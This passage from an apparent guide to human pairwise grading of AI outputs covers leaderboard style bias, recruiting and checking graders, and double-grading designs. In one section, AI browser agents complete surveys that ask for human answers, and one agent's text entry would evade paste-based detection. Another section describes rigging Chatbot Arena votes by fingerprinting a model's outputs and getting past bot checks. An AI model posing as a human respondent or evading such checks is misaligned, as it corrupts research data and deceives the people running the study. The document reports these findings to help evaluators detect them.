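| Feature | Change in odds | Win rate between two otherwise even answers |
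|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |

Each of these effects is small for a single vote, and the separate figures are less certain than they look because long answers tend to have more bold text and lists. Before length and language were added to the model, the figure for bold text was about 20%.

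Small advantages add up when a system has them in every answer. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. In late July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th on the public leaderboard without the leaderboard's own adjustment for length and formatting, and first with it.

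The evidence doesn't support treating the adjusted ranking as the true one. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with and without the adjustment against seven capability tests that involve no voting. Adjusting for formatting made the match slightly worse on all seven, though each difference was small enough to be chance. The rank correlation with the broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and to 0.635 when length and language were also adjusted for. One explanation is that good models also organise their answers well, so the adjustment removes some real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right.

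Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. People who read more may rely less on appearance. But visitors chose whether to continue, so those who did may already have been more careful readers or had different questions.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

Testing whether presentation changes the verdict requires varying the presentation while holding the content fixed, so votes on outputs as the models wrote them can't settle the question. King and Worthington (2026) ran such a test to check a result in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They took 134 reviews of 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts for detailed feedback, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same drafts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged which review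 of each paper was better.

A review won only if the AI judge preferred it in both orders, as Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. Claude's review won 132 of the 134 pairs, and in the other two the judge's choice changed with the order, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). The choice changed far less often than the 40% median above, presumably because few of these pairs were close.

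An AI judge might prefer the way AI writes, so King and Worthington had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in its own style without changing their arguments. None of the rewritten reviews won, and their average score went from 5.93 to 5.87 out of 10, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026). Claude also won all 44 pairs of reviews of similar length, so the judge's preference evidently did not rest on tone or length. Some rewrites may have lost details, as those in *PeerReveal* did, which would count against the human reviews, but Claude's reviews averaged 8.7, and a few missing citations are unlikely to explain a gap of almost three points.

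Human graders reached much the same verdict. Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing which was which. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that they also didn't know AI had written one review in each pair, so the hypothesis was hidden as well as the source. They chose the AI's review in 26 of 30 judgments. One editor chose it all ten times, and the other two chose it in 16 of their 20 judgments.

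The editors agreed with the AI judge 87% of the time and with each other only 80%, a difference 新智元 emphasizes. The comparison means little because a judge that almost always chooses the AI's review will agree with the editors about as often as they choose it, which was 26 times out of 30, or 87%.

There were also only three editors, and they judged the reviews without reading the papers, so they could not easily tell a sound criticism from a mistake stated confidently. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that they may not have been experts in the papers' fields. Graders in that position have to rely on how thorough and sensible a review sounds, which blinding cannot fix, but checking the facts can help. King and Worthington checked individual claims against the manuscripts and found an error in 15.9% of the checks on human reviews, compared with 5.5% of those on reviews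 that Claude had written without web access.

The rewriting test covered only the AI judge, so it doesn't show whether style influenced the editors. To test human graders, an evaluator can restyle a random sample of responses, check each rewrite for lost details, and give the original and restyled versions to different graders. If the win rate stays the same, style probably doesn't decide it. If the win rate changes, the evaluator should publish both win rates and say which one matches what users will read.

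## Choosing, training and checking the graders

The best grader for a pair depends on what the label should measure. In the customer-reply example, the customer who wrote the message knows best whether a reply answers it, but only someone who knows the refund policy can tell whether the reply is true. Evaluators can recruit the systems' users, crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks online), or experts in the subject.

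### Users, crowdworkers and experts

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Search Arena* that only the person who wrote a prompt knows the intent behind it. They collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web. Sometimes only that person can judge the answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT questions, and one answer in each pair drew on facts about their lives.

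But users don't always check what they read. On Search Arena, answers with more citations tended to win, and irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones (0.273 against 0.285 in a statistical model of the votes). On a similar site where researchers voted on answers to questions about scientific literature, however, supporting citations helped an answer and irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt it (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, *SciArena*, 2025).

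Crowdworkers are easy to hire in large numbers, but lay graders can be inconsistent on difficult material. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts and lay people rated emotional-support replies for soothing, reframing and endorsing. Agreement between two experts was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between lay raters, on a closely related scale, was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08. Averaging several lay ratings helped somewhat, with agreement between the lay and expert averages at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41.

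Experts also disagree on some hard cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), where people sorted texts into categories, agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on the texts that AI models disagreed about.

### The same pairs, graded by a crowd and by experts

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured how much the choice of graders changes the labels, using MultiPref, a public data set of 10,461 pairs of responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts who had passed a screening labelled each pair. A group of two has a majority only if both agree, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. Jha therefore relied mainly on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts.

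On those pairs, the crowd's label differed from the experts' 23.6% of the time. Usually one group named a winner and the other called a tie, but on 9.2% of pairs they named opposite winners. Jha calls 9.2% a minimum because pairs on which people agree are probably easier. Over all 10,461 pairs, the rate of opposite winners is 2.5% if every split vote counts as a tie and 29.8% under a rule that favours response A.

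Differences in expertise may not be the main cause of disagreement between graders. Jha compared labels from MT-Bench's creators and outside experts on 246 pairs. The two groups gave different labels on 30.5% of the pairs and picked opposite winners on 8.5%, rates similar to those between crowd workers and experts in MultiPref.

Yet experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order in both data sets. Each MultiPref model appears in about 3,500 pairs, so most disagreements cancel out in its average. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points.

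This was partly luck. The largest gap between neighbours in the MultiPref ranking was 11.1 points, but the other four were under 3, and the smallest was 0.8. Jha estimates that the two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping places, and that the chance of any change in the order was 28%. The chance of a change in the order would be 86% with ten models spread over the same range, and 99.97% with twenty. If a company's two models finish two or three points apart, different graders might likewise have reversed the result.

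Jha concludes that a stable ranking is not evidence that the individual labels are reliable. This matters most to people who use individual labels, for instance to test an automated judge. Three AI judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points, so a judge's rate of agreement with humans depends partly on which humans the evaluator hired. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that, among experts, an AI judge's scores for research reports correlated better with those of people who knew the general area than with those of specialists in the exact topic. Jha advises evaluators to report who did the grading and to keep each person's labels, because merged labels make this kind of comparison impossible.

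Comparing random halves of one group's labels can't reveal a bias the whole group shares, because the bias would appear in both halves. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot answers, found nearly the same overall preferences in random halves of its labels, with a reliability of 0.966 in one condition and 0.975 in the other, but both halves came from the same pool of people.

### Experts who checked other people's votes

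Another way to judge graders is to have experts relabel a sample of their pairs. In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) did this for a website where visitors run programs written by two unnamed models and vote for one. Two experts with more than five years of programming experience relabelled 470 sessions without seeing the votes. They ran all the code and had ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%. The experts agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, so on this measure the voters did about as well as another expert would have.

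The conditions were favourable because Zhuo and colleagues had kept only conversations with at least two exchanges in which the code had run, and 15 experienced volunteers had cast some of the votes. Running a program also exposes faults that are hard to spot by reading.

Agreement was lower on Search Arena, where three experts relabelled 100 votes and matched the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. Guessing would give 50%. Miroyan and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that users don't vote at random, but it doesn't show who was right when an expert and a user disagreed. The expert may have spotted an error, or may have misunderstood what the user wanted.

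On SciArena, a second researcher from a similar field labelled 400 pairs already judged by the 102 researchers whom Zhao and colleagues had recruited and trained, and agreed with the original vote 82% of the time. Three of the paper's authors also reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community. They didn't know the subject well enough to judge 17. Of the other 133, they considered 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% defensible but debatable, and 9.0% wrong. This is an easier test than blind relabelling, because the reviewers could see the votes they were judging and had built the site themselves.

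Surge AI reports a much worse result for LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena. It examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells expert labelling, so it benefits when customers distrust free votes. It does not explain in its post who relabelled the votes, how it chose them, whether the relabellers worked blind or how it counted ties. The treatment of ties could change what the 52% means, because random voters would disagree with a careful grader 50% of the time if there are two options and 67% of the time if a tie is a third.

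One of Surge's two examples does show a real weakness. A voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the round pan's area is about 64 square inches and the rectangular one's is 117. The three academic studies are better evidence because they describe their methods, but they cover code, web search and scientific literature, so they don't show how often voters make mistakes in ordinary chat.

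### Recruiting and qualifying graders

Evaluators should test graders' knowledge, because graders' own claims of expertise are unreliable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, and those who hadn't were right 69.0% of the time. Local students with expertise in the subject were right 80.8% of the time. The recruitment site's label "English language" may not have made clear that the researchers wanted people trained in linguistics.

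A high approval rate on a recruitment site isn't enough to qualify someone as a grader. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk and admitted only people with approval rates above 98%. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants came from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Some of those accounts may have belonged to the same person or to people working together, so if two of them graded the same pair, their agreement would be weak evidence that the grade was right.

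Training can start with practice pairs. For the customer replies, new graders might label ten pairs and, after each one, read which label the instructions call for and why. The feedback should stick to the written instructions. If the trainer also corrects matters of taste, graders learn to imitate the trainer, which raises agreement without making the labels more valid. SciArena's recruits received an hour of training before they began, even though they all had at least two peer-reviewed publications.

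A qualification test then uses new pairs with known right answers and gives no feedback. It should include the mistakes that matter most, such as a well-written reply with the wrong price. A short test is good at keeping out guessers but much worse at telling mediocre graders from excellent ones. Suppose the test has 20 pairs, each with a clear winner, and the pass mark is 16. Someone who guesses has a 0.6% chance of passing, a mediocre grader who is right 75% of the time has a 41% chance, and an excellent one who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance.

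### Time, pay and workload

A time limit makes the grading hours predictable. At ten minutes each, the 470 BigCodeArena sessions could take each expert no more than about 78 hours. But graders who run out of time have to judge by appearance, so the limit should depend on the length of the material. Ten minutes would be plenty for comparing two customer emails but far too short for GDPval's tasks, which took over an hour to compare.

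Paying graders by the hour is safer than paying them by the pair, which rewards rushing. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned $14 an hour for a task of about 30 minutes. At that rate, a pair that takes three minutes costs 70 cents. If graders received 70 cents per pair instead, someone who clicked through a pair every 30 seconds would earn $84 an hour.

The evaluator also has to decide how many people will share the work. Double grading 100 pairs of customer replies requires 200 labels, so ten graders would do 20 each, or about an hour's work. If one person did half of the labels, they would all reflect that person's taste. With 100 graders, each would do only two pairs, and the evaluator could hardly tell who was careless.

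### Graders who let AI do the work

A grader can paste both responses into a chatbot and submit its verdict as their own. If both graders of a pair use the same chatbot, their labels will often match, so double grading is unlikely to detect the problem.

Xu and Malkin measured AI use among 250 paid participants in a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They logged copying and pasting, and flagged people who copied questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every written answer, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. These rates may not carry over to grading, where most answers are clicks and leave no pasted text. To use the same method, an evaluator has to ask for a written reason with at least some labels.

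Some traditional checks worked badly. The flagged people were not faster than the others (their median time was 607 seconds against 372, though that difference could be chance), so a rule that removes only fast workers would have missed many of them. Chatbots can easily answer a question like "What's the shape of a red ball?", but the wording of the answers gave clues. Of the flagged people, 80.4% wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while 68.6% of the others wrote "round" or "circle".

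A multiple-choice question about the survey's text separated the flagged people from the rest better than expected. Only 67.4% of the flagged people answered it correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though every chatbot that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. The researchers suspect that people used AI for the written answers and then clicked carelessly through the other questions.

Preventing AI use is harder. Xu and Malkin flagged four of 50 people on Prolific for using AI, and none of 50 when they asked people not to use it, but the difference may be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to many useless answers, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Xu and Malkin recommend asking people not to use AI, asking at the end whether they did, and leaving paste enabled so that the software can log it.

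AI agents that operate a web browser can fill in the whole form. In tests in February 2026, Google's Gemini agent refused the survey all 90 times. Anthropic's Claude agent completed 17 of 30 ordinary surveys but none of the 30 that asked for human answers, while Perplexity's agent completed seven of those 30. Claude entered text without producing paste events, so it would evade the main check, but it also produced no keystrokes, which is suspicious. Agents change quickly, so evaluators should test current ones on their own grading page before recruiting graders.

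Evaluators can also have popular chatbots grade the pairs, then investigate any grader whose labels match one chatbot's far more often than other graders' labels do.

### Check items, attention checks and time logs

A grader who passes a qualification test may later get bored and careless. Check items, which are pairs with known right answers mixed in unannounced, show whether someone is still grading properly. They have to look like the other pairs, or graders will take care only when they recognise one.

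An attention check is an easy item that anyone who reads the material will pass. One version shows two identical responses, for which the right label in preference grading would be "tie". In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, and they gave identical pairs the top score of 5 in 46 of 48 judgments and a 4 in the other two. Passing shows only that the grader looked at both responses, so the evaluator also needs harder items, such as one with an invented refund policy, to find out whether graders check facts.

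A few check items will usually catch a grader who guesses throughout, but will often miss one whose attention comes and goes. Suppose each grader answers ten check items with two options each and has to get at least eight right. A careful grader who is right 95% of the time passes about 99% of the time, and a guesser passes about 5% of the time. Someone who works carefully on half the pairs and guesses on the rest passes about 45% of the time.

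Time logs can help identify such people. A label submitted ten seconds after two 250-word responses appear can't be based on a full reading. But a fast label isn't necessarily bad. On BigCodeArena, 72% of recorded interactions with the running programs lasted 30 seconds or less, and the experts still agreed with most of the votes they checked. Time logs are better used to choose which graders to examine than to delete every fast label.

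Exclusions can be large enough to affect the result. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgments, or 15.5%, because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or "other abnormal annotator behaviors". The last category is loose enough to let researchers remove labels they don't like. As with filtering pairs, the evaluator should fix the rules in advance, apply them before opening the key, and report how many labels they removed.

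Disagreeing with other graders shouldn't be enough to exclude someone. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal recruited four motivated computer science students to assess answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, yet their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Excluding graders for disagreeing would have removed careful people and inflated the measured agreement.

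### Repeated pairs

To measure a grader's self-consistency, the evaluator shows them some of the same pairs again, with the earlier labels hidden and preferably with A and B swapped. The gap should be long enough for the grader to forget their first choice. Only the first label counts toward the result.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), ten people judged 75 of their pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response as before in 68.0% of those pairs.

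| First label | Same response preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The remaining 32% includes any pairs that people now called "about the same", so full reversals may have been rarer. The gap between strong and slight preferences is expected, but with so few pairs it could be chance. The researchers still acted on the gap by training and testing their model of people's preferences only on the 291 pairs with a clear preference.

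Other graders have been much more consistent. SciArena's researchers gave the same label 94% of the time when they repeated their grading at least two weeks later. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, no repeated rating moved by more than one point on the five-point scale, even with the order reversed. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found one person who scored the same answer about Kanye West 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, and a second who gave identical text 47 and then 1. These cases came from a deliberate search for inconsistencies, so they don't show how common such inconsistencies are.

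Graders' self-consistency affects how much agreement to expect between them. Suppose there is no tie option and a grader picks their usual favorite of two responses 80% of the time. The chance that they give the same label twice is 68%, as in the memory study, because they could make their usual choice both times (0.8 × 0.8) or their unusual choice both times (0.2 × 0.2). Two people with the same taste who each vary as much as this grader would also agree only 68% of the time. Without repeated pairs to measure self-consistency, an evaluator might wrongly attribute their disagreements to different tastes.

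On SciArena, by contrast, researchers agreed with themselves 94% of the time and with each other 82% of the time. Most of the disagreement probably comes from real differences between people, which clearer instructions might reduce. If graders can't reproduce their own labels, the evaluator should look first for pairs that are too close to call or for careless work.

By the same arithmetic, inconsistency could explain some of the difference between crowd and experts in MultiPref. If everyone had the same taste and an 80% chance of following it, two people who agreed would both have chosen against their taste in 0.04 ÷ 0.68, or about 6%, of cases. Two such groups would then name opposite winners on about 11% of the pairs where each group agreed internally. Jha found 9.2%, so inconsistency alone could account for reversals at that rate. The AI judges' tendency to side with the crowd suggests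 some real difference between the groups, but the 9.2% can't be taken as the rate at which crowdworkers miss what experts see.

Each grader repeats too few pairs for graders to be ranked precisely by self-consistency. For a grader who is 80% self-consistent on 20 repeated pairs, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. Combining the repeats of all graders gives a much more precise estimate of self-consistency for the evaluation as a whole.

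### What bad votes do to a result

Zhao, Rush and Goyal also tested how many bad votes it takes to disturb a ranking. They took 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models, treated them as correct, and replaced some. They imitated careless voters with random votes, and hostile voters with votes for a model that someone wanted to promote.

| Model | Original rank | With 10% careless votes | With 10% hostile votes for this model |
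|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |

Careless votes moved two of the three models by five places, and hostile votes raised all three by four to eleven places. A shift of one or two places may be noise, since Llama-2-7b-chat fell two places when 1% of the votes were hostile votes cast in its favour.

To cast hostile votes, someone has to recognise the model they want to promote. A developer can do this by checking how likely each response is under their own model. In tests on three models, this method recognised at least 91% of their responses and rejected at least 86% of responses from other models. Zhao, Rush and Goyal also got 100 automated queries past the live site's bot checks in October 2024, voting "tie" each time to avoid distorting the ranking.

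In a comparison of two systems, careless votes do less harm than hostile ones. Suppose the new model would win 60% of careful votes. If 10% of the votes are random, its win rate falls to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50%, or 59%. If that 10% all go to the old model, its win rate falls to 54%. Random votes don't change the winner on average, but the same share of hostile votes would lower a true win rate of 52% to about 47%, making the old model the winner.

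When ten graders share the work equally, each supplies 10% of the labels. One biased grader could therefore skew that share without an organised attack, so nobody who helped build either system should be a grader.

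## Having two graders judge every pair independently

With only one label per pair, an evaluator cannot tell a considered judgment from a wrong click. If a grader clicks the wrong button on 5% of 200 pairs, those ten mistakes go into the result. If a second grader labels the same pairs independently and misclicks just as often, both will misclick on the same pair only about once in 400 pairs. When only one of them misclicks on a pair they would have agreed about, the mistake shows up as a disagreement.

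The share of pairs on which the two graders agree is also an estimate of reliability, and the pairs on which they disagree form a list for an adjudicator. The list can help find problems in the instructions. If many of the customer replies on it offer refunds, for example, the instructions on refunds are probably unclear.

### Keeping the labels independent

To keep their judgments independent, the two graders should not see each other's labels, should work on separate screens, and should not discuss any pair until both have labelled all of them. Each should also get the pairs in their own random order. If both work through the same order, they get tired on the same pairs, and a mediocre reply may look good to both after a run of bad ones.

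Graders can easily lose their independence by accident. One might ask a colleague about a hard pair, or ask the organiser, who then posts the answer to everyone. The software might also fill in the first grader's label as a default to save time, so the second grader can agree by doing nothing. Suppose two graders would agree on 64% of pairs when working alone, but one copies the other's label on a quarter of the pairs. Their measured agreement is then 25% + 0.75 × 64%, or 73%, and the extra nine points can be mistaken for reliability.

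Discussion between graders is useful if it happens before or after the grading. In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026), two people rated AI responses against a written policy. They discussed how to read the instructions using a 36-item pilot, then separately rated all 528 items in the main study. The researchers computed agreement from those separate ratings. They used a fixed rule to select the 100 items (19%) on which the ratings differed too much, and the two raters resolved these together after both had finished. If the researchers had computed agreement after this step, those 100 items would also have counted as agreements. Both raters came from the researchers' own institution, so they may still have shared assumptions that no procedure would remove.

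### Reading a table of double labels

Suppose two graders each label the same 200 pairs of replies from systems X and Y. Because each grader saw the replies in a different order, the software replaces the letters A and B with the systems they refer to before comparing the labels. It can use X and Y as code names, so nobody has to open the key.

| | Grader 2: X better | Grader 2: tie | Grader 2: Y better | Total |
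|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader 1: X better** | 70 | 12 | 18 | 100 |
| **Grader 1: tie** | 10 | 14 | 8 | 32 |
| **Grader 1: Y better** | 16 | 8 | 44 | 68 |
| **Total** | 96 | 34 | 70 | 200 |

Each cell counts the pairs that received one combination of labels. For example, on 18 pairs grader 1 preferred X and grader 2 preferred Y. The graders agreed on the 128 pairs (70 + 14 + 44, or 64%) on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Of the 72 pairs they disagreed on, they preferred opposite systems on 34 (18 + 16), and on the other 38 one grader called a tie and the other had a preference (12 + 10 + 8 + 8).

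The totals show how often each grader used each option. They are similar here, but totals can be similar even when graders disagree on many pairs. Each grader preferred X on about half the pairs, but they both preferred X on only 70. Comparing cells on opposite sides of the diagonal can show whether one grader favours a system more than the other grader does. The opposite preferences split 18 to 16, so there is no noticeable difference here. A split of 30 to 4 would suggest that grader 1 favours X, or that grader 2 favours Y.

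Ties are the least reproducible label in this table. Grader 2 matched 70 of grader 1's 100 preferences for X and 44 of the 68 for Y, but only 14 of the 32 ties. A result like this is a good reason to check how the instructions define a tie.

### Who grades which pairs

The simplest plan is to give every pair to the same two people. In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) did this with 350 pairs of small pictures that text-only language models had drawn by writing code. The two people agreed on 247 pairs, or 70.6%, with a margin of error of about five points. Fifteen of the pairs were attention checks that contained blank pictures. If both people passed all 15, they agreed on 69.3% of the real pairs. The difference is small here, but evaluators should leave such easy items out of the agreement figure.

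Having the same two people grade every pair gives the most information about how their judgments compare, including whether one of them favors a particular system. Their labels alone can't show whether two other people would agree as often or, when the two graders disagree, which of them has the unusual view.

A rotating pool spreads the work over more people. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, had six caregivers and four experts compare replies to simulated dementia patients. Three of the ten graders judged each of 400 pairs, producing 1,200 labels, or 120 per person on average. Because the resulting agreement describes the whole pool, it is a better guide to what other caregivers and experts would do. But any two graders shared only about 27 pairs on average, too few to judge how well they agree. The evaluator can still compare each person's labels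 with those of everyone who graded the same pairs.

Having graders share few items also limits the later analysis, because some methods for testing an AI judge against people require all the graders to have labelled the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a test for pools of graders who each label only a few items. In its simulations, tasks with few labels per item needed more items.

The rotation should mix the graders thoroughly. If two people take the first 50 pairs and another two take the next 50, a difference between the batches may come from the graders or from the pairs. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such batches using toxicity ratings of social media comments, with 20 comments to a batch. They simulated two models, randomly corrupted 30% of one model's labels, and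 counted how many labels a statistical test needed to tell the models apart. When the simulation drew raters separately for each comment, 500 labels were enough on seven of eight measures. When it kept each batch with its own raters, four of those seven measures needed 2,500 labels and the other three needed 1,000. An analysis that ignores who gave each label can therefore make a result look much more certain than it is.

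Double grading takes the least work when it covers only a subset. Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, did this when checking an AI judge's verdicts on 100 automated workflows, which people graded singly rather than in pairs. One author marked 82 workflows as valid or invalid and another marked 40, so both graded 22 of them. Neither knew the AI judge's verdict or which model had produced the workflow. They agreed on 20 of the 22, or 90.9%, but with so few items the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 72% to 97%. The other 78 workflows had no second human label that could expose a mistake.

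A double-graded subset can represent the whole set only if the evaluator draws it at random and makes it fairly large. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of the 288 agreement figures they found, 91 came from subsets, whose median size was 200 items. They estimate that measuring a chance-corrected agreement of 0.8 to within 0.05 takes about 500 items, and they recommend at least two labels on every item where the budget allows.

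For the 200 pairs above, the plans compare as follows, assuming that graders agree 64% of the time:

| Plan | Total labels | Labels per person | Pairs any two people share | Contested pairs found | Margin on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same two graders | 400 | 200 | 200 | 72 | ±7 points |
| Pool of ten, two per pair | 400 | 40 | 4 or 5 | about 72 | about ±7 points |
| Two graders, 50 random pairs in common | 250 | 125 | 50 | about 18 | ±13 points |

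When the two graders for each pair are drawn from a pool, "grader 1" and "grader 2" in the table of labels refer to different people from pair to pair, so you can't learn any one grader's habits from the row and column totals.

### More pairs or more labels per pair?

Four hundred labels can cover 200 pairs twice or 400 pairs once. If the only aim is a precise win rate, 400 pairs are better. To see why, score each label 1 for X, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for Y. In the 200-pair table, the variance of these scores is about 0.20. Roughly 0.095 of it is shared by both graders (the covariance of their scores) and reflects real differences between pairs, some of which favour X and some Y. The other 0.109 or so is disagreement between graders. With N pairs and K labels on each, the variance of the average score is

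0.095 / N + 0.109 / (N × K).

A second label shrinks only the part that comes from graders, while a new pair shrinks both.

| Design | Labels | Margin of error on X's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 pairs, one label each | 200 | ±6.3 points |
| 200 pairs, two labels each | 400 | ±5.4 points |
| 400 pairs, one label each | 400 | ±4.4 points |

These margins leave out any general leaning a grader has towards one system. Only more graders can average that out.

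The calculation also assumes that new pairs take no effort to obtain. With the variances above, adding second labels improves the win-rate estimate more than adding new pairs for the same total effort, once obtaining a pair takes over 1.75 times as much effort as labelling it. Customer messages already exist, so new pairs take little effort to obtain. In GDPval, a professional took nearly four times as long to complete a task as an expert took to make a first comparison, so extra labels are the better use of effort unless the work of completing the task is spread across comparisons of many models.

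Published results differ because researchers have measured different things. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared spreading a fixed budget across all items with concentrating it on fewer. Spreading did better at all 15 combinations of settings tested, significantly so at 14. Extra labels on the same item still helped, but less each time. On IEMOCAP, a collection of emotional speech, the first additional label cut the prediction error by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. On two other collections, the later label also reduced the error by 30% to 40% as much as the earlier one. The paper presents these as findings about particular collections, not a general rule.

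*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion on seven datasets. For a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 labels per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible. Pandita and colleagues' results help explain the conflict. When they compared models on the most common label for each toxic comment, one label per comment was most efficient. They also measured how closely a model reproduced the whole spread of opinion, using conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. On several of these measures, 1,000 labels were enough when they were divided among ten conversations, with 100 labels each.

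A win rate is an average over prompts, and ten customer messages would be a poor guide to the rest. Collecting many labels per pair makes sense when an evaluator wants to measure how much people disagree, for instance to find which replies split customers evenly.

A tiny difference between two systems is hard to find however the budget is divided. In Lee's analysis, the evidence in a set of judgments grows with the number of judgments times the average squared margin, where the margin is how far the chance of preferring one system is from 50%. If the margin on every prompt is half as large, the evaluator needs four times as many judgments for the same amount of evidence.

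When pairs are easy to get, a reasonable compromise is to double grade a random 100 pairs and collect one label on each of another 200. This also takes 400 labels, and it gives a margin of about ±4.9 points on X's score and ±9 points on agreement. Double grading every pair is better when each label has to be right, for example because the evaluator will use the labels to test an automated judge.

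### Rules that need no adjudicator

Contested pairs still need a final label, or a reason for not having one. In the survey by Klie and colleagues, 34% of the papers for which the question arose used a majority vote and 14% had someone decide the cases by hand. Another 46% didn't make their method clear. That is a serious omission, because the rule can change the result. Here are three rules applied to the 200 pairs, with a tie worth half a win:

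| Rule | X wins | Ties | Y wins | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every disagreement | 70 | 14 | 44 | 60.2% |
| Count every disagreement as a tie | 70 | 86 | 44 | 56.5% |
| A preference beats a tie, and opposite preferences make a tie | 92 | 48 | 60 | 58.0% |

Dropping the 72 contested pairs gives X the largest lead because those pairs are split almost evenly between the systems. It also discards over a third of the data, and the resulting win rate applies only to pairs people find easy to judge.

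Nedungadi and colleagues dropped the 103 pairs on which their graders disagreed. Of the remaining pairs, 126 had a winner and 121 were ties. Two AI judges had matched individual graders 74.8% and 71.3% of the time, and on the agreed pairs they matched the human verdict 82.4% and 76.7% of the time. These rates were higher because the remaining pairs were easier to judge. For one comparison of two models, only 21 of 60 pairs were left, and the 95% interval for the win rate ran from 53% to 92%. Dropping disagreements probably doesn't explain the whole loss, since about 42 pairs should have remained at 70.6% agreement. Many of the missing pairs were presumably agreed ties.

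Counting disagreements as ties keeps every pair, but it mixes pairs the graders judged equal with pairs they disagreed on. Of the 86 ties in the table, both graders saw no difference in only 14, and they had opposite preferences in 34. Evaluators who use this rule should report these groups separately. Counting a pair as a win when one grader has a preference and the other calls a tie suits cases where one grader may have noticed a flaw that the other missed, but it also turns one person's weak preference into a win.

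When two graders share only some of the items, some evaluators keep one grader's label for the shared ones. Iyer and colleagues used the second author's label on all 22 shared items when they combined the two sets. This is harmless when the graders disagree on two items, but it would amount to single grading if they disagreed on 72.

A majority vote needs a third label. Song and colleagues took the majority of three labels and counted one vote for system X, one for system Y and one for a tie as a tie. This gives the same result as ordering the three labels from X through tie to Y and taking the middle one, so a system never wins a pair on a single vote.

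Having three graders judge all 200 pairs would take 600 labels. A third grader can't change the majority where the first two agree, so asking a third grader to judge only the 72 pairs where they disagree gives the same final labels with 472 labels in total. On the 34 pairs where the first two graders have opposite preferences, the third grader's choice becomes the final label, even if it is a tie.

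## Settling disagreements with an adjudicator

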